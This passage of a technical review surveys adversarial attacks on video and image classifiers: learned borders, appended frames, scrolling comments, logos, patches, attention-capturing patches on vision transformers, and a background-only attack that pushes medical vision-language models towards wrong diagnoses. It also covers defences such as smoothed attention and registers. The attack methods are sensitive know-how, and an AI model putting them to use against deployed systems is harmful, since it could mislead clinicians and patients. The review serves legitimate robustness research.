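| How the border fits into the image | Accuracy, width 1 | Accuracy, width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image keeps its size, input grows | 10.53% | 0.1% |
| Image shrinks, then receives the border | 33.87% | 0.1% |
| Border covers the outermost pixels | 43.78% | 0.12% |
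| Image receives the border, then both shrink | 56.12% | 1.19% |

The attack is weakest when the border is shrunk along with the image, probably because shrinking blends the border's colours with neighbouring pixels. Thin borders lose much more of their effect than wide ones.

The video result shows that a classifier can fail because of pixels outside the object even when the performer and the original scenery are intact.

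### Frames added in time

Extra frames are the temporal equivalent of a border. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added closing frames with text such as "thanks for watching" and perturbed only those. In the basic test, two of the network's 28 input frames carried the perturbation. That is 7.1% of the input, close to the share taken up by a two-pixel border.

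When the attackers computed a new perturbation for each clip, they fooled six video networks on 95.1% to 100% of the UCF101 clips that the networks had classified correctly. The range on HMDB51 was 96.8% to 100%. They also tried one universal perturbation for all clips. In a third test, they computed the perturbation against five networks and used it on the sixth.

| Network | One perturbation for all clips, UCF101 | One perturbation for all clips, HMDB51 | Network left out of the computation, UCF101 |
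|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 98.1% | 97.8% | 39.5% |
| I3D-Inception | 69.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| CNN+LSTM | 47.1% | 45.7% | 77.6% |
| C3D | 98.1% | 96.9% | 20.8% |
| ResNet3D | 96.6% | 94.1% | 6.4% |
| P3D | 98.4% | 97.4% | 59.0% |

A single perturbation was enough for four of the six networks on both datasets, but it was nearly useless against I3D-Inception on HMDB51. Success rates on networks not used to create the perturbation ranged from 2.0% to 77.6%. The weakness is therefore widespread, but the perturbation that exploits it is often specific to one network.

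Universal perturbations on the original frames usually did worse than the added frames. Against P3D on UCF101, for example, they succeeded on 20.7% of clips, compared with 98.4% for the added frames. The proposed explanation is that all the attacked clips share the same closing frames, so updates computed from different clips point in similar directions, whereas updates to the original frames tend to cancel out. The same reasoning would apply to a border. However, the budgets were not equal, as the average change per pixel against P3D was 0.25 on the added frames and 0.11 on the original ones.

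Some attacks that aimed at a chosen wrong label, however, worked better when they changed the original frames than when they changed the added frames. On UCF101, I3D-Inception gave the chosen label for 84.6% of clips after changes to the original frames and for 27.4% after changes to the added frames. Causing any error is easier than causing a chosen one, because many directions of change lead to some wrong label.

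The control for the added frames is less extensive than the one for borders, which tested black and random borders on the entire validation set. In one illustrated example, a bench-press clip kept its label when followed by the plain closing frame but was classified as "surfing" when that frame was perturbed.

Attack success fell slowly as the perturbed square shrank from 100% to 50% of each added frame, then dropped sharply at 20%.

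### Comments, logos and patches

On some video sites, viewers' comments scroll across the picture from right to left. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, turned such comments into an attack. An image-captioning network writes the text from the first frame. A second network chooses where each comment starts and how transparent it is, and learns from the classifier's answers by reinforcement learning, which rewards choices that work. The reward is

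$$r=\log\big(1-p(y\mid X_{\text{adv}})\big)-\lambda\,\text{IoU},$$

where $p(y\mid X_{\text{adv}})$ is the probability of the correct label for the altered clip and IoU measures how much the comments overlap one another. This is a black-box attack, one that uses only the classifier's outputs and needs no gradients.

Four comments overlaid on the video, covering 4.8% to 7.5% of it on average, fooled three networks on 90.1% to 99.5% of clips from UCF101 and HMDB51. Random search achieved much of this success. Given as many tries as the trained search, it fooled C3D on 68.8% of UCF101 clips by varying the comments' positions and transparencies, against 90.1% for the trained search. For LRCN, which runs an image network on each frame and a recurrent network over the results, the figures were 97.4% and 99.5%. A classifier that fails so often under randomly placed text is sensitive to clutter in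 general. Random search keeps the best of many tries, so a single random placement would succeed less often.

The comments sometimes cover the performer. The reward penalises overlap between comments but not overlap with people. The attackers chose the version that covered the least of the salient region, the part of the frame likely to draw a viewer's eye, only when several versions had succeeded. Their measure of coverage in that region ranged from 0.7% to 2.5%. An unknown part of the success may therefore come from hiding a hand or a tool.

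Logos have a natural place in the corner, away from the action. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LogoStyleFool*, built a black-box attack around them in three stages:

1. Starting from random noise, the attack searches for small pictures that the classifier, after enlarging them, assigns to a wrong class.
2. Style transfer redraws ordinary logos in the colours and textures of these pictures. Reinforcement learning then chooses the logo, the style, the size and the position.
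3. A further search adjusts the pixels inside the logo until the label changes or the attack runs out of queries.

The reward in the second stage penalizes the logo's area and its distance from the nearest corner of the frame. On UCF101, the finished logos covered about 6% of the picture and caused errors on 97% or 98% of clips for C3D and 92% or 97% for I3D, depending on the budget in the third stage. The first two stages alone caused errors on 79% to 85% of clips. Forcing a chosen label was much harder, and the first two stages succeeded on only 5% to 9% of clips. The pixel adjustments in the third stage raised this to between 31% and 58%.

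The penalty draws the logo towards a corner but does not prevent it from covering the actor. For C3D, an average logo covered 733 of the frame's 12,544 pixels, about the area of a 27-by-27-pixel square, and lay 11.7 pixels from the corner. If it was equally far from both edges, it reached 35 pixels in from each, nearly a third of the way across the frame and far enough to cover the head or raised arm of someone who fills the picture. When Cao and colleagues removed the distance penalty, the average distance grew to 35.2 pixels and the logos obstructed the action. Success rose slightly and untargeted attacks needed far fewer queries, so moving the logo towards the performer made the attack easier.

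*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the smallest patches. Its attack uses only the predicted label, not the label's probability. It cuts rectangles from a video of another class, pastes them onto selected frames, and reduces their area as far as it can while the label stays wrong. To do this it uses differential evolution, which combines candidate patches into new ones and discards the worst.

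| Attack | Clips with a wrong label | Average share of the video covered | What keeps it off the performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned border, width 4 | 97.95% of all clips, including earlier errors | 12.9% | Lies outside the frame |
| Two closing frames | 95.1–100% | 7.1% | Come after the clip |
| Scrolling comments | 90.1–99.5% | 4.8–7.5% | Only a preference among successful versions |
| Stylised logo | 92–98% | 5.8–6.0% | A penalty on distance from the corner |
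| Patches from another video | 100% | 0.7–6.1% | Nothing |

On a network with non-local layers, which combine information from distant positions, patches covering 0.7% of the video were enough to change the prediction for every UCF101 clip tested. The patches could lie anywhere, and in all six untargeted tests they covered some of the salient region. Forcing a chosen label required patches covering between 7% and 26% of the video. At the upper end, about a quarter of the altered clip is footage of the target action, so predicting that action is unsurprising. For untargeted attacks, patches of noise or plain colour had to cover about 5 percentage points more of the video than patches of real footage.

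Of these video attacks, only the border and the added frames are clearly confined to pixels outside the performer. Small additions such as comments, logos and patches can also change the label, but their published success rates combine changes outside the performer with changes on top of the performer.

### Mixing in the scenery of another action

Li, Ni and Pang published a 2025 attack that uses scenery directly, though it also alters the performer. The method, from Li, Ni and Pang, in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, takes a video from each class, removes the people and the objects they handle, and keeps a frame of what is left. If $X$ is the clip to attack and $B$ a clip made by repeating such a background frame, the starting point is

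$$\tilde X=0.8\,X+0.2\,B .$$

Reinforcement learning selects the background that most misleads the classifier. Ten steps of PGD then push the clip's classification towards the background's class. These steps change pixels across the whole frame, including on the performer, and keep each pixel value within 16 levels of the original.

The attackers compute the perturbation on a network whose gradients they know, then test it on other networks. In their comparison of methods, the attack succeeded on 69.31% of clips from UCF101 and 75.69% from Kinetics-400, compared with 11.88% and 15.54% for ordinary PGD. On four video transformers, the success rate ranged from 57.75% to 72.50%.

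Adding the background-mixing step to plain PGD raised the attack's success rate on UCF101 from 9–17%, depending on the target network, to 35–60%. The scenery itself may cause this improvement. Networks trained on the same videos may learn the same links between places and actions, so a trace of a swimming pool would lead them all to predict swimming. But the experiment compared background mixing only with no mixing, and mixing in any other picture might also help.

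The image experiments by Li and colleagues favour the second explanation. They added background mixing to several existing attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The success rate of MI-FGSM, which does no mixing of its own, rose by 5.6 to 11.2 points on unseen networks. The success rate of AdMix, which already mixes in ordinary pictures from other classes, changed by between −1.5 and +2.6 points. Most of the benefit on images therefore seems to come from the mixing itself, and little from the scenery. Video classifiers may depend more on scenery, which could be tested with a version of the video attack that mixes in people without their surroundings.

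### Object-only and background-only attacks

None of these video experiments compares attacks on the performer with attacks on the background under the same budget. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison on still images. It uses 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and separates object from background with an interactive segmentation tool. The attack could change one, three or five pixels to any colour, using differential evolution to search for the best positions and colours.

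| Network | Pixels changed | Success, whole image | Success, object only | Success, background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 1 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 51.4% |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 92.0% | 79.0% | 48.2% |

Restricting the single-pixel attack to the object eliminated 4% to 9% of its successes, while restricting it to the background eliminated 52% to 58%. A background pixel can change the label, but the best pixel to attack is more often on the object. Wang and colleagues conclude from these tests and from one-pixel attacks on ImageNet that more meaningful regions are more vulnerable.

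In the last two rows, changing five background pixels worked less well than changing three, although an attacker with five pixels could repeat the three-pixel attack. The search must therefore have missed successful attacks. This may be because it picks positions across the whole image and cancels any change outside the permitted region, so some of the five pixels may have no effect.

Wang and colleagues also ran a more thorough search, aiming at each of the nine wrong labels in turn and counting the attack as successful if any of the nine attempts changed the image's label. This raised the success rates. Five background pixels fooled VGG-16 on 66.8% of images, up from 48.2%, and five object pixels fooled it on 90.6%. The success rate of background attacks on VGG-16 was 47% of the rate for object attacks with one pixel and 74% with five. Part of that increase is a ceiling effect, since object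 attacks had little room left to improve. With the same change from one pixel to five, the ratio rose from 59% to 65% for NiN and fell from 56% to 52% for AllConv.

These results say little about faint changes to every background pixel, because a pixel-count budget favours the region with the most sensitive single pixels. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss at pixel $i$, with one grey value per pixel for simplicity. For small changes within a region $R$, the largest possible rise in the loss is approximately

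$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in R}|g_i|\ \ (\ell_\infty),\qquad \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i\in R}g_i^2}\ \ (\ell_2),\qquad c\sum_{i\in \text{top }k}|g_i|\ \ (k\text{ pixels}),$$

where $c$ is the most a single pixel may change and the last sum runs over the $k$ most sensitive pixels in the region. Only the $\ell_\infty$ formula adds up every pixel at full strength.

In a hypothetical image of 32 by 32 pixels, the object covers 256 pixels and the background covers 768. Each grey level of change raises the loss by 0.03 at an object pixel and by 0.01 at a background pixel.

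| Budget | Rise in loss, object only | Rise in loss, background only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, up to 100 levels | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| $\ell_2$ budget of 10 levels | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 level | 7.68 | 7.68 | 1.0 |

The object is three times as sensitive per pixel as the background in every row. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the two attacks are equally strong because the background has three times as many pixels. If the object were smaller, the background attack would be stronger.

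The same arithmetic applies to a video in which a violinist fills a quarter of the frame, because background pixels again outnumber object pixels three to one. A one-pixel experiment and a faint attack on every pixel could therefore rank the two regions differently on the same classifier, and both could be correct. The formulas hold only while the loss changes roughly in proportion to the change in pixel values. Changing one pixel by 100 levels is well outside that range, so the example shows how the budget matters but doesn't predict success rates.

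Whether two regions get equal budgets also depends on how the budget is measured. A limit of five pixels allows the same number of changed pixels in either region, but an $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a larger total change in the larger region. A researcher can keep the per-pixel limit to compare how much an attacker would lose by being unable to change each region. Comparing how sensitive the regions are for their size requires equalising their areas as well, for instance by attacking random subsets of the background with as many pixels as the object.

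### Saving queries by attacking salient regions

The closest video evidence on perturbing the object itself comes from *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which describes a black-box attack on UCF101 and HMDB51. The researchers expected changes in salient regions to mislead a classifier more efficiently than changes across the frame. They used a saliency detector to select those regions, usually in the foreground, and a second procedure to leave out some of the frames. They then searched for a small perturbation to the selected regions of the remaining frames.

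On UCF101, the median number of queries needed to fool C3D fell 28%, from 17,998 to 12,940. The average change over the whole video also fell, from 4.25 to 3.03 levels, and every attack still succeeded. Selecting frames without selecting regions reduced queries by only about 9%, so most of the reduction came from the spatial restriction.

These savings might seem to prove that the foreground matters most, but a smaller search space saves queries too. In a preliminary test on 30 videos, Wei and colleagues varied the share of each frame open to attack:

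| Share of the frame selected | Success | Median queries | Average change within the selected region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 16,085 | 4.0 levels |
| 60% | 100% | 14,125 | 5.8 levels |
| 40% | 100% | 12,336 | 7.0 levels |
| 20% | 90% | 8,770 | 8.7 levels |

The search took less work as the region shrank, but it needed much stronger changes to the remaining pixels and, at 20%, failed on a tenth of the videos. The need for stronger changes indicates that the excluded pixels also mattered.

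Attacks aimed at a chosen label showed the same pattern. For C3D on UCF101, restricting the region and the frames reduced the median number of queries from 207,945 to 167,217, but the average change over the whole video rose from 9.1 to 10.9 levels. Wei and colleagues suggest that the salient parts of the original clip may contribute little to the target class. If so, pixels elsewhere in the frame could be useful to the attacker.

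The saliency detector also doesn't identify who is performing the action. It selects whatever looks unusual in a frame, which could be a bright sign on the wall as easily as the violinist. The experiment doesn't include an attack restricted to non-salient pixels. Such an attack, on a region equal in area to the salient one, would separate the benefit of attacking the foreground from the benefit of searching fewer pixels.

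## Measurements inside the network: how a distant change reaches the decision

A change in the corner of the frame can affect the label either through convolutions and the average over the frame or through self-attention. Most experiments on the network's internals use still images, so how well their results apply to video depends on how closely video networks resemble image networks.

### Averaging over the frame

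The 3D residual network described earlier averages a last feature map of 7 by 7 cells per time step, so each cell makes its own contribution to the class scores. Let $m_i$ be the amount by which cell $i$ favours the correct class over its closest rival. For one time step, and leaving out constant terms, the correct class leads by

$$m=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}m_i .$$

Suppose the lead is 2 and the attacker controls 10 of the 49 cells. To erase the lead, the attacker must lower those ten cells' contributions by 98 in total, or an average of 9.8 each. With control of all 24 cells in the outer ring, the average would be about 4.1, and with control of every cell it would be 2.

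The average contribution is 2, so 9.8 is a large shift, but averaging does not prevent it. One cell that falls by 98 lowers the average as much as ten that each fall by 9.8. If the network took the median instead, ten altered cells could not push the result outside the range of the other 39.

The attacker can also affect cells over the object. A cell's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. Each convolution three positions wide widens this region by two positions, and a position covers more pixels each time the network halves the resolution. In an 18-layer version of the network, the first convolution is 7 pixels wide and the four stages after it add 16, 28, 56 and 112 pixels, for a total of 219, almost twice the width of a 112-pixel frame. A pixel at the edge can therefore affect a cell centred on the violinist, and even the corner cells depend on nearly the whole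 picture.

Pixels in the middle of a receptive field have more influence than pixels near its edge because more paths connect them to the output. After two convolutions that are three positions wide, five neighbouring inputs can affect one output, through 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths respectively. The imbalance grows with every layer.

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found a matching pattern in still images. They replaced one 16-by-16-pixel square at a time with an optimised patch and recorded the success rate at each position. On ResNets, patches near the centre worked best. Because most photographs have their subject in the centre, they repeated the test on images with the subject in a corner, and central patches still worked best. They suggest this is because central pixels affect more neurons.

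An attack on the object and an attack on the background may therefore differ in strength simply because the object is usually closer to the centre of the frame. Position could explain part of the advantage of object pixels in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Attacks at the edge can still work, since a learned border alone fooled a 3D convolutional network on UCF101.

### How one token can take most of the attention

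If one token's score before the softmax is higher than those of $n-1$ equal others by a lead of $a$, its self-attention weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+n-1}.$$

A 224 by 224 pixel image, cut into 16 by 16 squares, gives 196 tokens. A 16-frame clip at the same resolution, cut into tubelets that cover the same squares and span two frames each, gives 1,568.

| Lead in score | Weight among 196 tokens | Weight among 1,568 tokens |
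|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 22% | 3% |
| 6 | 67% | 20% |
| 8 | 94% | 66% |
| 10 | 99% | 93% |

A lead of 8 gives one token 94% of the weight in the image but only 66% in the clip. The token in the clip needs an additional lead of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1, to reach 94%, because it has eight times as many competing tokens.

This dilution hinders only an attacker who changes a few frames, and it doesn't protect against a logo that stays in the corner for the whole clip. Such a logo can fill eight tokens, one for each time step. Eight tokens with a lead of 8 each together receive 94% of the weight, the same share that one such token receives in the image.

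When the other tokens attend mostly to one token, they all receive mostly that token's value. The layer adds this to each token's existing features, so the violinist's features are not lost at once, but the same thing can happen again in later layers.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how an attacker can obtain such a lead. In many trained transformers the queries lie close together, the keys lie close together, and the two clusters are far apart. Moving one key towards the cluster of queries raises its score with all of them at once. They studied this in a simplified layer where each token has $d$ random entries with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. A token's query is the token multiplied by $-s$, and its key is the token multiplied by $s$. The attacker may change each entry of one token by up to $\epsilon$. On average, the attacked token then gains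 a lead of

$$a\approx s^2\,\mu\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{d}.$$

With $s=\mu=\epsilon=1$ and $d=64$, the lead is 8. Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to a token inside the network, not to a pixel. In simulations by Lovisotto and colleagues, a smaller change is also enough when the weights are larger, the tokens have more entries or their mean is further from zero.

Training pushes real networks towards this vulnerable state. The largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices measures how strongly a layer can amplify a change. In the first layer of the image transformer ViT-B, this value was 0.80 before training and 60.96 afterwards. In DeiT-B, which has the same design but was trained differently, it reached 175.28.

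### Patches that capture attention

Ordinary PGD makes little use of this weakness. Changing a token can affect the output through the attention weights or through the value the token passes on, but the softmax is usually so close to saturation that the gradient through the weights is about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added an objective to the attack that raises the score of the patch's key before the softmax. One version averages this score over all queries, and another uses only the classification token's query.

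A patch of 16 by 16 pixels was placed in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It was optimised separately for each photograph and could take any colours. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. The table gives accuracy under the strongest form of PGD, with and without the added objective that targets the classification token.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary loss | Attention aim added |
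|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Accuracy fell to 0% for two small transformers and to 0.1% for ViT-B. The ordinary loss alone caused most of this drop, so the table does not show that capturing attention was the main cause. The patches were not checked against object masks, although a small square in the corner will usually miss the subject.

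The same group's test on DETR, an object detector that runs a transformer on features from a convolutional network, isolates the effect of attention better. The attacker optimised a 64-by-64-pixel patch near the top left corner only to attract attention in the first transformer layer. On one version of DETR, this cut the detection score (mean average precision, out of 100) from 54.4 to 2.1, while a patch optimised for wrong outputs cut it only to 31.8. The scoring ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the patch was suppressing detections of objects elsewhere in the image.

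At this size, the attention-only patch beat the ordinary one on all four versions of DETR, but at 48 by 48 pixels it did so on only two. Capturing a detector's attention can therefore be enough to cause errors, though the ordinary loss is sometimes as effective.

Gu and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size trained in the same way. Averaged over all patch positions, one optimised patch of 16 by 16 pixels fooled the transformer DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images that both networks had classified correctly, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 30.6%. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. Natural damage such as noise or blur affected ResNet-50 more. When it covered 96 of the 196 squares in an image, DeiT-small failed on 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. Self-attention seems to help a network disregard damaged squares but also to make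 it more vulnerable to a patch designed to attract attention.

The patch's position in the image made little difference to the transformers, whether or not the subject was in the centre. Its alignment with the token grid mattered more. Shifting a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless, but on DeiT-tiny a patch shifted by exactly one token still worked on about 29% of images. When the patch covered parts of several tokens from the start, its success rate on DeiT-small dropped from 61.5% to 47.9%.

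Their remedy, smoothed attention, divides every score by a temperature $T>1$ before the softmax:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k\exp(Z_{ik}/T)} ,$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for the query of token $i$. With $T=2$, a lead of 8 counts as a lead of 4, and the patch's share among 196 tokens drops from 94% to 22%. Smoothing made the transformers more robust to patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced their ordinary accuracy. An attacker can still regain 94% by doubling the lead to 16, so the defence raises the cost of capture without ruling it out.

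Results from two other designs suggest that attention is the source of the weakness. MLP-Mixer cuts images into the same squares but has no self-attention, and a single patch fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin, a transformer whose tokens attend only to others in a local window, was also about as robust as the convolutional networks.

Smaller design choices also have large effects. On CIFAR-10, patches fooled a ResNet-18 in 51.3% of cases when it used weight standardisation, which rescales its parameters, and in 71.1% when it also used group normalisation. A difference between two networks can therefore be attributed to attention only if their design and training are otherwise the same.

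### Strong patches and faint ones

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), another attack on still images, adds up the attention that each token receives in the fifth layer and attacks the token with the highest total. One patch of any colours, placed this way, reduced the accuracy of the transformer DeiT-S to 6.25%. For ResNet-50, a gradient map chose the position, and accuracy fell to 24.00%. Random positions worked nearly as well against DeiT-S, leaving it with 7.41% accuracy, but clearly worse against ResNet-50, which kept 31.57%. Many random positions must fall on the background, so an attacker who has to avoid the object probably loses little against DeiT-S.

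Adding a reward for attracting attention lowered DeiT-B's accuracy only slightly, from 22.12% to 18.95%, and only after Fu and colleagues removed the part of the gradient that conflicted with the aim of causing an error. When they simply added the two aims together, the attack was much weaker and left accuracy at 63.46%.

The transformers' disadvantage also depended on how strong the patch was:

| Largest change to a colour value in the patch | Accuracy of DeiT-S | Accuracy of ResNet-50 |
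|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 66.83% | 51.16% |
| 32 levels | 45.83% | 35.18% |
| 128 levels | 14.50% | 24.64% |
| Unlimited | 6.25% | 24.00% |

Fu and colleagues found that the transformer was the more robust of the two networks under small budgets. Gu and colleagues found the opposite. With changes limited to about 8 levels, one patch fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. They trained both networks with the same recipe and averaged over all patch positions, while Fu and colleagues used the published networks and chose the most promising position. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The two groups agree about strong patches, but it remains unclear whether self-attention makes a classifier more vulnerable to faint changes in a small part of the background.

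### Attention to plain background without an attacker

Transformers can attend strongly to an empty patch of sky or wall in an unaltered image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this to a small group of tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest version of DINOv2, an image transformer trained without labels, about 2% of tokens had norms roughly ten times those of the rest. These tokens tended to appear where an image patch looked much like its neighbours, typically in plain background.

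To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. Given a high-norm token, a classifier identified the token's position in the image 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for a normal token. But it identified the model of an aircraft in the image 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.1% for a normal token. A token over empty sky therefore held little information about the sky and a lot about the aircraft. They interpret this as the network finding squares with redundant content and reusing their tokens to store information about the whole image.

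The remedy is to add registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image and that the network discards at the end. Networks trained with registers no longer produced high-norm tokens in the image, and their attention maps became smoother. ImageNet accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, with DINOv2 going from 84.3% to 84.8%.

Registers can also work without retraining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, seem to produce the high-norm tokens. They copied these neurons' strongest activation to a chosen position and set the neurons to zero elsewhere. This moved the high norm to that position, and the classification token's attention followed. Moving it to an added blank token cleaned up the attention maps and left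 ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off everywhere reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs this activity somewhere.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2023 claims on more networks. Swin and PVT, in the last column, are hierarchical transformers, which merge tokens in stages.

| Claim from 2023 | Plain transformers | Hierarchical transformers |
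|---|---|---|
| Tokens that draw unusual attention have high norms | True of the largest DINOv2, but not of the next size down | Not established |
| High-norm tokens come with large size | Large networks have them, but so do some small ones, such as OpenCLIP-B | Small networks have them too |
| They lie in redundant areas | Confirmed for three networks | Weak in Swin, absent in PVT |
| They hold more information about the whole image | Confirmed for three networks | Slightly true of Swin, reversed in PVT |
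| Registers remove them | Confirmed for DINOv2 | Not tested |

The two smaller versions of DINOv2 had no such tokens, and what causes them is still unknown. These studies all used still images. Video transformers might produce even more of these tokens, because a wall that stays the same throughout a clip is redundant in time as well as in space, but this is a guess.

### Are high-norm tokens an opening for attackers?

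These background tokens could plausibly carry a distant change to the decision, because the classification token attends to them and they contain information about the whole image. An attacker who could alter one of them would seem able to influence the label directly.

In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) make the related conjecture that attacks exploit the very large activations found in big transformers. They trained ten extra tokens to keep the features of attacked images close to those of the originals. When the tokens were kept secret from the attacker, DINOv2 networks retained between 30.5% and 69.9% accuracy, and the larger networks benefited most. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because the attacker computed the perturbations without the tokens and might have done better with them.

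Their other results count against a central role for high-norm tokens. Under PGD on the whole image, with changes of up to 8 levels, DINOv2 retained at most 0.3% accuracy without registers and at most 0.9% with them, so taking the high-norm tokens out of the image gave almost no protection. The small and base versions, which have no such tokens according to Baxevanakis and colleagues, fell to 0.0% without registers. However, a whole-image attack this strong could hide a difference in vulnerability to attacks on the background alone.

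An experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that it may be difficult to put information into these tokens. CLIP often misclassifies an object if someone has written another word on it. This attack succeeded on 50.5% of their test images. When they moved the high-norm activity onto the tokens that covered the writing, the success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing with its average colour. Those tokens no longer carried information about what their squares showed. A faint perturbation in a plain square might be lost in the same way when its token takes on a high norm. A stronger one might prevent the token from gaining a high norm, because the square would no longer resemble its neighbours. None of the work described here tested either possibility.

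In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) decomposed activations in the eighth layer of DINOv2-small into separate features and removed the five most active. Doing this to the high-norm tokens lowered the similarity between the network's representation and the original by 0.31%. Doing it to register tokens, in a version of the network trained with registers, lowered the similarity by 48.17%.

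This is only weak evidence that high-norm background tokens hardly matter to the result, because Varma and colleagues may have measured ordinary tokens. They simply took the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, in a network where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no abnormal ones. Removing the five least active register features also had nearly the same effect as removing the most active (47.05%), so the large drop comes more from disturbing the registers in general than from losing particular content. A direct test would be to attack equal numbers of high-norm and ordinary background squares in the same network.

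### Moving attention off the object in medical scans

*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) considers attention in an attack on medical images that is confined entirely to the background. The targets are vision-language models, which describe a scan in words. A segmentation network first marks the region that matters for the diagnosis. The attack then perturbs only the ten largest square areas outside that region, by up to 16 levels, to move the image's features towards those of a wrong diagnosis. The attackers compute the perturbation on other networks and transfer it to the target.

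An additional term in the loss moves attention away from the diagnostic region:

$$L_{\text{attn}}=\log A_{\text{fg}}-\log A_{\text{bg}} ,$$

where $A_{\text{fg}}$ and $A_{\text{bg}}$ are the total attention on the foreground and on the perturbed background. If 70% of the attention is on the foreground and 30% on the background, the term is 0.85. If the shares are reversed, it is −0.85. The attack minimises the term together with its main loss.

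Because Ghosh and colleagues also ran the attack without this term, their results can serve as a causal test. GPT-4 judged how far each altered diagnosis departed from the original one, on a scale where higher scores mean a more successful attack:

| Target model | Without the attention term | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.46 |
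| MedVLM-R1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The attention-shifting term made the attack more successful on all three models. The background-only attack had some success without the term, so deliberately shifting attention is not required.

The comparison shows that adding the term helps, but it is less certain that the term works by moving attention in the target models. The attackers computed attention on their own networks, and the scores do not show where a target such as Gemini attended. The term also lowered the altered images' average similarity to the originals from 0.88 to 0.85, so part of the gain may come from a stronger perturbation. A control term that moved attention between two background areas, with the same loss of similarity, would separate these explanations.

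## Attention maps under attack, and whether the shift causes the error

When an attack changes a classifier's label, a saliency map of the attacked image often highlights the surroundings instead of the object. Some researchers conclude that attacks work by moving the network's attention. The map alone is weak evidence for this, because the shift can appear or disappear depending on which class is mapped. A stronger test is to train a network to keep its map in place under attack and check whether it also keeps the correct label. Most of these experiments use still images.

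### Adding time to Grad-CAM

For still images, as described earlier, Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient. For video, that average also runs over the $T'$ time steps left in the chosen layer:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{T'Z}\sum_{t,i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{tij}},\qquad \text{map}^c_{tij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k_{tij}\Big),$$

where $Z$ now counts the positions in each time step. A feature map has one weight for the whole clip, so the saliency map changes over time only where the features do.

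*Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies Grad-CAM to Video Swin, a video transformer, on unaltered tennis clips. The map follows the moving rackets in one example, but in another it covers the court but not the players.

In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how often Grad-CAM maps peak away from the performer, using 24 classes of UCF101 with boxes around the performers. On unaltered clips, the brightest point of the map missed the box by more than 7 pixels 51.7% of the time, although the 3D convolutional network, R(2+1)D, labelled 97% of clips correctly. A map that peaks off the performer is therefore not a sign of an error. The maps were also coarse in time, with two time steps for a 16-frame clip.

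### How the choice of class creates a shift

Selvaraju and colleagues show that in networks that average their last feature maps before a single linear layer, such as ResNets, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method called class activation mapping. The map's values before the ReLU then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. An invented example uses this to follow an attack on a corner logo:

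| Region | Violin map, before | Violin map, after | Baseball map, before | Baseball map, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
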